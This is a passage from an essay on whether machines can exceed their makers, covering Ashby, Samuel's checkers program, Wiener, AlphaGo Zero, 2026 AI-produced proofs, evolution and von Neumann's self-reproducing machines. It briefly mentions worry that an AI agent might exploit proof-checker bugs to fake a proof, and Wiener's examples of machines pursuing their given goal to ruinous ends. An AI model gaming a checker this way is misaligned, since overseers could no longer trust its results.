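Audiences may also be less gullible than the argument implies. Vicsek and Pinter cite the media researcher Jenny Kitzinger, who studied how people in Britain talked about biotechnology. She found that most did not treat science fiction films as a simple guide to what would happen.

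Nearly everyone has seen or heard of films like *The Terminator*, so researchers can find hardly anyone unexposed to them for comparison. If the films had changed how the whole public thinks about AI, a comparison between heavy and light viewers would miss it. Three quarters of the students in Budapest did not like science fiction, but many of them still borrowed its images, which also spread through memes, stock photographs and conversation.

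An influence that reaches everyone is very hard to prove. Comparing countries with different stories might help. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese fiction. But Japan and Britain differ in many other ways that could affect what people think of machines.

Experiments on topics other than AI suggest that fiction can change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics, although many had assumed they would.

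Showing that fiction has distorted the debate also requires knowing which fears are false. The Royal Society's 2018 report put much of what AI stories depict decades or even centuries away. That view was common then, but it looks much less certain now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Stories can mislead people by making an unlikely machine seem close or a likely one seem like fantasy.

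## Can a machine outdo the people who designed it?

In 1952 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* He presented its argument the same year at one of the Macy conferences, where engineers, biologists and social scientists met to discuss cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

Ashby excluded machines that win only by calculating further ahead than their designer can. If the designer can see three moves ahead, the machine is limited to three as well. To win under this rule, the machine must judge positions better than the designer does, and the designer has no better judgement to give it.

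He thought such a machine was possible. The designer connects it to a source of randomness, such as a Geiger counter, and the machine uses the random signals to vary how it plays. It will sometimes try things the designer would never have thought of. Most of them will be bad, but over many games the machine keeps the variations that lead to wins and drops the ones that lead to losses.

Suppose a chess machine scores a position by giving separate weights to the number of its pieces, how freely they can move, and the safety of its king. It changes one weight at random, plays a hundred games against its old self, and keeps the change if it wins clearly more than half of them. Then it tries another change. This procedure doesn't depend on how well the designer plays. The designer has to know how to build a machine that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, which is much easier than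 knowing how to play great chess.

### What randomness contributes

The engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information. A string of random numbers contains nothing about chess, and a machine that chose its moves at random would play terribly. If randomness adds nothing, the machine's skill must come from somewhere else, most obviously the designer.

Bigelow was right about the random numbers. A random source produces a lot of information in Claude Shannon's technical sense, because nobody can predict its signals, but none of that information is about chess. Ashby's argument still holds because he did not rely on randomness alone. The random source only generates changes, and the results of the games show which changes are good.

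A game that can end in a win, a draw or a loss provides at most about 1.6 bits of information. A machine needs about 20 bits, or at least 13 games, to pick the best of a million settings. In practice it would need far more, because luck affects results and a single game shows little about any one setting. This information comes from the rules of chess and the opponents' play, so the designer need not have had it. The designer chooses what counts as success, but can know what checkmate is without knowing how to achieve it.

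The more serious difficulty is time, because twenty weights with ten possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, and a machine that varied them blindly might never find a good one. Ashby had shown that a machine could in principle outplay its designer, and he later extended the idea to an "intelligence amplifier", but he had not built a chess player that could beat him.

### The checkers program that beat its author

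In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. It needed only eight or ten hours of machine time to learn this.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move. Samuel supplied 38 features that he thought might matter, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it should count for or against a position.

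The program learned by comparing two scores for the same position, one calculated immediately and one calculated by looking ahead. If looking ahead gave a better score, the first had been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had favoured the position. It also dropped features that seemed useless and tried others from the list.

In Samuel's program, one version, Alpha, adjusted its weights in this way while playing another, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, in case Alpha had stopped improving. This was an early form of *self-play*, in which a system learns by competing against copies of itself.

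In one test of 28 games, Alpha played extremely badly for the first seven. It then improved, and some fairly good amateurs who played it around games 15 to 21 called it "tricky but beatable". By the end, it was described as "a better-than-average player". It still had odd gaps, such as being unable to use two kings to finish off a lone king in a double corner.

Samuel's program did what Ashby had described, but with very little randomness. It learned so quickly because it corrected its weights in a definite direction after each move instead of trying changes at random. Both schemes needed feedback, but chance was only one way to generate changes to test.

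Samuel wanted the program to invent its own features but had found no satisfactory way to make it do so, so he still had to supply them. Expert players also used some concepts that he could not define well enough to program. The program did not become a champion, and his 1967 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that it still could not outplay masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work nevertheless left the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

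Samuel's program disproves the task claim, that a machine cannot beat its designer at a given task. It also partly meets Ashby's stricter condition, because its judgement of positions improved through play. It is weaker evidence against the originality claim, since every feature it weighed came from Samuel's list.

### Wiener's thesis and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He attacked the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought the checkers program supported his case, and saw originality both in its unexpected tactics and in the weights it had learned.

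Wiener was mainly worried about control. He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they might not understand it in time. Just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop, people might work out what a fast machine was doing only after it had finished.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the excerpt quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He writes that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

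Samuel took this side even though his own program had outplayed him. He was writing about intentions, while Wiener's thesis was about abilities, so both could be right. Samuel's program gained its skill by learning, but he set its goal when he told it that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he had told it the opposite by reversing one sign, it would have learned to play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and would have kept getting better at it.

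His maxim is still too strong. Samuel did not put the final weights into the program, because he didn't know them. They resulted from both his instructions and the games the program played, so he could not have worked them out beforehand from the instructions alone. Accepting this doesn't require believing in magic or giving up any belief about the human will.

Samuel's denial that machines have a will also doesn't answer Wiener's warning, because the machines in Wiener's examples need no will to do harm. They pursue exactly the goal they were given. In one example, a machine that runs a bottle factory for maximum output could bankrupt the owner with unsaleable bottles before he realises he should have stopped it. In the other, a machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing everything its country cares about, including survival.

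Wiener and Samuel swapped views on what computers could do. In a 1952 paper, Wiener judged machines to be far below the brain in organisation and complexity, and saw little danger in them. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, observed that Wiener's paper had mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones. Samuel still considered Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified".

### Can a creator lose to its creature?

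Wiener asked in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion, whether any creator, even a limited one, can "play a significant game with his own creature". He took the question from the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which God contends with the Devil for human souls. In Jewish and Christian teaching, God made the Devil, so a real contest would mean that God is not all-powerful and could lose to something he made.

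Wiener left the theological question open, but pointed out that an inventor who builds a game-playing machine is a limited creator whose results people can observe. After a day or so of learning, Samuel's program beat him "rather consistently" for a considerable period. Samuel was no expert, and he could win again after some more instruction and practice. The game was significant because either side could win and both could improve.

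Wiener also considered the reply that the designer, Samuel, had built all this intelligence into the machine. He granted that this was true in one sense, but argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, Samuel would have had no trouble beating it. This doesn't quite follow, because someone can know exactly how an opponent works and still lose because the opponent calculates faster. But the argument does show that knowing the program's method did not give Samuel its skill.

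Wiener thought a machine could learn any activity that has a clear, objective test of success. Chess has such a test, because players know whether they have won even when they are unsure how to win. Without one, he wrote, the activity is like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the hoops walk about and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Since then, many of the clearest cases of machines outdoing people have come from fields with a clear, objective test.

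### Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero

The most famous early chess machine, the Mechanical Turk, fitted Samuel's maxim because it was a hoax with a human player hidden inside (Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*). The Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built it in 1770, and it beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin.

Ashby would not have counted Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as a case of a machine outdoing its designers. Chess programs like Deep Blue won largely by brute force, searching through enormous numbers of moves and replies. A player typically has about 38 legal moves, and a game lasts about 84 turns, so the programs could not search to the end of the game. They still needed a way to judge unfinished positions, which Deep Blue's programmers developed with help from grandmasters.

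Deep Blue therefore refutes the task claim but barely affects the originality claim. A defender of Lovelace can say that it did what people knew how to order, only much faster. Ensmenger writes that computers got much better at chess, "but increasingly no one much cared." He argues that focusing on brute-force search produced few theoretical insights.

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, came much closer to what Ashby had in mind. It played Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned partly from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules but no human games or list of useful features, and it started by playing at random.

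AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used these estimates to look ahead. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. Samuel's program had also looked ahead to correct its first estimate of a position, but AlphaGo Zero's network learned for itself what to look for on the board.

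After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It had rediscovered openings that people developed over centuries, and had found variations that it came to play more often. This refutes the task claim even if "creator" includes every Go player in history, because AlphaGo Zero played better than all of them without learning from any of them.

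AlphaGo Zero is also good evidence against the originality claim, because nobody supplied its strategies. Its designers did choose the rules, the learning method and the goal, but human champions did not invent the rules of Go either, and people still credit them with original moves.

### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Zhang and colleagues trained chess models only to predict the next move in games between weak players. The models did not learn from wins and losses, yet those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 outplayed everyone they had learned from.

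Zhang and colleagues took the training games from about a billion that people had played online in 2023. They gave the models each game as a line of text, with no picture of the board. To measure the models' strength, they had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

The improvement came from lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely move. In a typical language model, a move with original probability *p* gets a new probability proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. Suppose 40% of players would find the sound move in some position, and the rest would split evenly among three blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the sound move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 57% of the time,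 and at 0.1 more than 99% of the time.

Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors, but the method fails when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall for one tempting blunder and 40% find the sound move, a temperature of 0.1 makes the model blunder about 98% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can surpass a single teacher if the teacher knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one. It can also surpass a group of specialists who each play well in one kind of position and randomly in all others, because their random moves don't form a majority for any one move.

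In the experiments, low temperature helped a lot in a few positions rather than a little in all of them. For the model capped at 1000, the estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. That makes sense in chess, where one blunder can lose an otherwise well-played game.

To explain why the model capped at 1500 did not surpass its teachers, the researchers looked at positions that came up often and found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be like a careless player rated 1500, but that more than carelessness separates a 1500 from a 2000. Better players' mistakes presumably come more often from shared gaps in understanding.

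These results refute the task claim when "creator" means the people who supplied the data, and they show that training by imitation does not by itself limit a model to its teachers' level. They do not refute the originality claim, since Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### New mathematics in 2026

Like chess, mathematics meets Wiener's condition, because a proof is either valid or not. It is also a much better test of originality than chess, since the first proof of a theorem cannot have been copied.

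The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

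In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. Sumner told it to try again and mostly sent encouragement, such as "believe in yourself", while it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

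This is a clear case against Lovelace's objection in its original form. Sumner could not have ordered the machine through the steps of the proof, because he did not know the mathematics and nobody knew the steps. A note on the resulting paper, by Claude (2026), credits the argument to Claude and the question to Sumner. The proof did combine the work of several human mathematicians in a new way. Anyone who discounts it because they think recombination is never original would also have to discount much of human mathematics.

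*Scientific American* covered the August result under the headline *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

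Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

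The independent programs mattered because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though he had never seen one try without being asked to. He had just written a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and the community used it to check Alpöge's code. People can thus be confident in a proof they did not find and do not yet understand.

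The credit is harder to divide than it was in August. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for months. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A person and a machine together did what no person had managed, so the proof refutes the task claim less directly than AlphaGo Zero's victories do.

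The proof is stronger evidence on originality. In March, Tao said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof contains something original. At least one crucial part of it came from Claude. Mathematicians will have to extract the ideas from the code before they can judge how original those ideas are, which may take a while because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

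The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound, into its separate frequencies, and computers use it constantly. For decades the standard fast method took about *n* log *n* steps for a signal with *n* values. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that on 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the transform, and multiply whole numbers, in very slightly fewer steps. Mathematicians had widely believed that *n* log *n* was the best possible for multiplication.

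On 24 November OpenAI proved how many operations the Fourier transform needs in the standard linear-circuit model, a simplified description of computation that uses only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The number is about *n* times the square root of log *n*, and no method in that model can do better. For a million values, leaving out constant factors, that is about 4.5 million operations, compared with 20 million for the standard fast Fourier transform (FFT). Andreas Maier described the result in "The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims..." (December 2026). The proof has a machine-checked version in Lean.

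The Fourier results refute the task claim and, by any ordinary standard, the originality claim. People could not have given the machine a faster method they did not know, and most experts doubted that a faster method for multiplication existed.

None of these results refutes the breadth claim, that a machine cannot exceed people across nearly all intellectual work. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof, and the guests may disagree about whether the wedding was a success. Wiener's condition could therefore limit what machines can easily learn from feedback, but it does not imply that they must remain less capable than their makers.

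The claim that machines cannot set off runaway self-improvement has also not been refuted. A machine found a faster Fourier transform that other machines can run, but this does not by itself make the next AI system better at finding algorithms. AI would refute the claim only by speeding up AI research, with gains that kept growing from one system to the next.

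## What does evolution show about lesser things making greater ones?

Arthur Samuel, DeepMind's engineers and the people who train Claude are intelligent, so a sceptic can suspect that their machines' abilities came indirectly from them. Evolution is a clearer test because natural selection has no intelligence to pass on.

Offspring differ slightly from their parents and pass some of those differences on to their own offspring. Differences that help them leave more offspring become more common, and later differences build on these. Over enough generations, this process can turn a patch of light-sensitive skin into an eye without any understanding of what an eye is.

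The small steps are essential. Suppose a device works perfectly only when 100 switches are all in the right position. Someone trying whole combinations at random would need about 10³⁰ attempts. If each correct switch improves the device a little, they could test the switches one at a time and finish in 100 tests. Evolution must have used this kind of shortcut, because life can have tried only a minute fraction of the possible spellings of even one gene. A gene of 1,000 letters has about 10⁶⁰² possible spellings, while Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth.

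In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that the theory of evolution made "Absolute Ignorance" the artificer. It implied, he wrote, that a perfect and beautiful machine could be made without anyone knowing how to make it, which he thought was absurd. The philosopher Daniel Dennett liked to quote the passage because he thought MacKenzie had described the theory exactly and was wrong only in thinking it absurd. Dennett compared Darwin with Turing, who showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is, an ability Dennett called "competence without comprehension."

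Natural selection produced the human brain without any understanding, which contradicts Paley's argument that a more intricate thing needs a greater maker. By 1863, Butler had seen that people could improve machines in much the same way, by keeping the better ones.

### Kelly's paradox of up-creation

Kevin Kelly uses the term *up-creation* for the making of something greater than its maker. In his essay on The Technium, he accepts that evolution, "a very dumb process", did this when it produced human minds. But he thinks mutation, selection and inheritance explain how it happens but not why, and neither of the two possible answers he sees satisfies him.

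The extra ability that evolution produces comes from the environment rather than from nothing. Which creatures survive depends on facts about the world, such as how cold the winters are and how fast the local predators run. A population that has lived through many winters ends up with thicker fur because the animals with thin fur died. Ashby's chess machine would have learned from its wins and losses in the same way. Some critics say that information can't increase in such a process, but that is a separate dispute about what "information" means.

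The other answer is that people got their intelligence from a greater intelligence hidden in the universe. Kelly attributes versions of this view to mystics and to supporters of Intelligent Design. Nobody can refute it by pointing to a new case of up-creation, because believers can credit the hidden intelligence each time, as Asimov's robot Cutie credited his Master. But the view gives no reason to doubt that machines can exceed their creators, since an intelligence that could give people their intelligence through mutation and death could presumably do the same for computers through training.

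Kelly's own doubt is whether people can create minds greater than their own. He argues that a mind must reach some threshold before it can create a better one. A frog couldn't write a program that catches flies, and a chimpanzee probably couldn't create a mind either. He writes that people assume they are above the threshold largely because they can imagine a greater mind. He suspects they may be little better at creating one than chimpanzees are, and merely have more active imaginations.

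This is a fair warning about designing a mind by understanding it. But natural selection produced minds without any understanding, so understanding can't be necessary for every way of making one. People who train a machine need to be able to set up a process that learns and to tell good results from bad ones. Frogs can't do that either, so there may well be a threshold for it, but people have evidently passed it for chess and for parts of mathematics.

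### Von Neumann's machine that builds machines

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann noticed that factories and living things seem to follow opposite rules. As he explained in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which his editor Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death, people who think about machine tools find it obvious that a tool is more complicated than the things it makes. When the same people think about living organisms, they find it just as obvious that organisms produce others like themselves, and that over long periods their descendants have become more elaborate.

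The case from machine tools rests on an argument that von Neumann had set out in a lecture in Pasadena in September 1948. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he reasoned that a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, as well as the equipment to read the description and do the building. The maker should therefore be more complicated than the product, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before.

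To test this, he imagined a machine floating in a reservoir among an unlimited supply of loose parts. About a dozen kinds would be enough, such as rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut, and simple switches. He then described three components:

1. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
2. The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
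3. The controller, C, runs A and B in turn, gives the new machine its own copy of the description, and cuts it loose.

If the description is of A, B and C themselves, the machine builds another A, B and C, copies the description, and attaches the copy. The result is identical to the original.

The description covers only the machine, and the copier gives the new machine a copy of that description. If the description had to include itself, it would need to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. Living cells also use their DNA both as instructions and as something to copy, although nobody knew the structure of DNA until 1953. Von Neumann remarked that the description does roughly the job of a gene, but he thought real genes probably hold only general cues and not complete plans.

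So far the child only equals its parent. It can also exceed it. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X, and let D be any extra device. A parent consisting of

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D)

produces

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D).

The child has everything its parent has, plus D. This is a modest gain, because somebody had already written D into the description. The growth also stops after one generation, since the child can only make copies of itself.

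For growth to continue, the description has to change. Von Neumann considered what would happen if one element of it changed at random. A change in the part that describes A, B or C will usually leave the child unable to reproduce. But if the change is in the part that describes D, the child can still reproduce and pass on a new device, D′, that nobody designed. Paley's self-copying watch had no way to pass on a useful accident like this. Most accidents are not useful, so something must still select the useful ones, as natural selection does for living things.

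Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain *complexity threshold* can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. Above the threshold, he said, this process could "become explosive" if properly arranged.

### What von Neumann proved and what he guessed

The self-reproducing machine is the solid part of this work. Von Neumann designed a detailed version in an imaginary world of square cells, each in one of 29 states. He died in 1957 before finishing it, and Burks completed it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, reports that the machine and its description would have taken up about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the time. Nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995.

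The design leaves out fuel, repairs, and how such a machine could arise. It still refutes the rule that a maker must always be more complicated than its product, because one exception is enough.

Von Neumann's threshold is a conjecture. In 1948 he said only that complication at its lower levels is "probably degenerative". A year later he guessed that the minimum would be in the millions of parts, but admitted he had no good estimate. He also had no satisfactory definition of complication, and compared his position with that of physicists who had to study simple systems for a long time before they could define energy and entropy.

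He did not prove that machines above the threshold would improve either. In his last manuscript on the subject, he listed questions he meant to settle, and he promised to show that machines can build other machines and reproduce themselves. He also asked whether they could evolve into more efficient ones, but said an answer would not mean much without a clearer definition of "efficiency".

According to *From Idea to Reality*, Nils Aall Barricelli began by hand, on graph paper, with numbers that copied themselves along a strip of squares and sometimes mutated. He saw that they would never become anything more than plain numbers, so he changed the rules to let a number copy itself only with the help of another. When he ran this version on a computer at Princeton in 1953, groups of numbers began to reproduce together, repair themselves and live as parasites. In 1960 he made rival groups play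 a simple game for space, and their play improved in some runs but not in others. In at least one run, a parasite stopped its host from improving.

Barricelli's plain numbers could reproduce and mutate, so those two abilities are not enough for more complex forms to evolve. The system must also make such forms possible, as biology does. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote in 1979 that complex organisms could evolve from simple ones without any redesign of the basic machinery of life, because only the genetic instructions had to change. He thought everything biologists had learned since 1948 tended to confirm von Neumann's view.

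Von Neumann's threshold is different from Kelly's, though the two are easy to confuse. A bacterium has no mind, but it is above von Neumann's threshold because it reproduces and can have descendants more complex than itself. Kelly's threshold concerns what a mind can deliberately create. People are above von Neumann's threshold, but that doesn't show whether they are above Kelly's.

### Could engineers repeat what evolution did?

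People who expect human-level AI often argue that evolution has already shown the way. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument in steps, which with his later clarification run as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents them, they will.

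Chalmers used "before long" loosely, to mean within centuries. Possible obstacles include a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

His reason for the second premise was that people have foresight and evolution did not, so people should be able to do the same job much faster. Shulman and Bostrom quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had made a similar point about flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

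Chalmers noted that someone could resist the argument by saying that evolution had supernatural help, needed an enormous amount of luck, or depended on a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce. He still thought the argument was reasonable as an initial case.

Even if the argument succeeds, it extends only to human-level intelligence, because evolution went no further. Chalmers added that most methods of making AI can be improved. If a learning algorithm produced a human-level machine, a better algorithm with more training should produce a better machine. This would fail if human intelligence were the highest possible, or the highest that people can create, but neither seems likely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence often requires more energy and a longer childhood, and that natural selection favours it only when its benefits outweigh these drawbacks. It would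 be a coincidence if a brain good enough for survival on the African savannah had also reached the limit of intelligence.

A sceptic can do better by attacking the second premise, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and engineers have neither. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to run evolution again. They assumed about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any one time and a billion years of nervous systems. With a simple model that needs about 1,000 operations a second for each neuron, simulating all this in one year would take about 10³⁷ operations a second. Cruder and more detailed neuron models gave a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed 10¹⁶, and they judged that another century of hardware progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

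Much of that effort would be wasted, though, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. A lot of selection was for other things, such as success in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been fatal before. An engineer could skip most of this. Shulman and Bostrom had no good way to estimate how much this would reduce the effort, but thought it might be by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵.

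Developers have since avoided the problem by using learning algorithms that adjust each weight in a definite direction, as Samuel's program did, instead of breeding billions of random networks and keeping the survivors. The enormous amount of computation needed to repeat evolution therefore doesn't show how much AI requires, although it is a good reason to doubt anyone who proposes to build AI by blind trial and error.

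### The planets where it didn't work

Treating human evolution as evidence has a subtler problem, called an *observation selection effect*. People would see that evolution had produced them whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody lives on the planets where it failed to evolve, so people can't tell from the mere fact that they evolved whether this was easy or extraordinarily lucky.

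If evolution produced intelligence only through great luck, engineers might need just as much luck to build it. A sceptic can therefore accept that evolution produced intelligence and still deny that this shows that AI is feasible.

How much the effect weakens the argument from evolution depends on an unresolved question about how to reason from one's own existence. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in those ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of heads.

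Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. Before you look at the room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so you end up thinking heads and tails are equally likely.

Applied to evolution, the second assumption very strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because the universe would then contain far more observers. But it favours that view almost regardless of what biologists find, and it also implies that there are certainly infinitely many observers if there is any chance that there are. Anyone who finds this reasoning too quick has to use self-sampling instead and look for evidence whose presence the selection effect does not guarantee.

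Some of that evidence comes from other animals, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in the line that led to the people asking the question. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses still evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. So it can't be extraordinarily hard for evolution to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal.

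This evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once, so that step might have been a fluke. The step from a crow's abilities to a human's has also happened only once. An octopus's brain might work in a way that could never develop into anything like a human mind, just as a chess program can't easily become a scientist.

The timing of evolution tells us a little about how unlikely the recent steps toward intelligence were. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. Some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour. Among the few people who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same amount of time, and about that much time is left at the end. The Earth probably has a little over a billion habitable years left. If that is roughly the usual gap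 between very unlikely steps, there can't have been many of them. Hanson calculated that if there were seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth did. Under the same model, it is very likely that no more than one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Sceptics can also argue from timing. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took nearly all of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. He reasoned that it should have appeared sooner if it were easy to evolve, and concluded that it probably never appears on most planets.

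Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument, but not severely. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), repeats their conclusion and treats the case as a warning that even familiar arguments for AI need careful checking. Selection effects don't affect the narrower conclusion that unintelligent processes can produce intelligence, which holds no matter how many planets failed to produce it.

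### Is there a ladder to climb?

All these arguments assume that one mind can be greater than another, which Kelly (2017) denied in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED. He compared the idea of a scale of intelligence to the ladder of evolution from fish up to people, which biologists have abandoned. Every living species has come through the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so in that sense a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person.

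Kelly argued that minds don't form a ladder either. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that AI will bring "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", meaning a great variety of strange new minds.

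He is right that intelligence has many parts, but if, as he concludes, it is meaningless to say that a machine is smarter than its maker, it is also meaningless to say that a machine can't be. His conclusion also undermines his earlier essay, in which he calls an armadillo "vastly superior" to its single-celled ancestor.

The breadth claim doesn't need a single scale, because people can compare a machine with the best humans one task at a time. Kelly disputed this claim too, writing that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so no single machine will do everything better than people do. In two centuries of industry, nobody has built one machine that beats an average person at every physical task.

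That prediction could still prove true of broad AI systems. But trade-offs mainly limit designs that have the same resources. A modern laptop beats one from 1990 at practically everything because it has so much more memory and speed. An AI could similarly be worse than a specialised program at each task and still better than people at all of them.

An intelligence explosion doesn't need a single scale of intelligence either. Chalmers restated the argument with two abilities. The first, such as programming, must help a system create systems with still more of that ability. The second can be anything people care about, such as scientific reasoning, provided that it improves as the first one does. If programming ability improved without limit and scientific reasoning didn't improve with it, the explosion would be real but much less interesting. Kelly's point about variety applies here, because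 abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

### How fast could it happen?

Engineers need not be as slow as evolution, which depended on each generation growing up and breeding, and could not copy a useful trait from one species to another. They can also solve a problem differently, as they did with flight by using propellers and fixed wings, which Kelly points out were unknown in nature.

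But evolution has done better than engineers at some things, such as self-repair. Von Neumann noted that a damaged membrane rebuilds itself, while a vacuum tube with a short circuit stays broken. Nobody can tell from biology alone whether engineers could surpass evolution at building minds, as they have at flight, or would lag behind it, as they have at self-repair.

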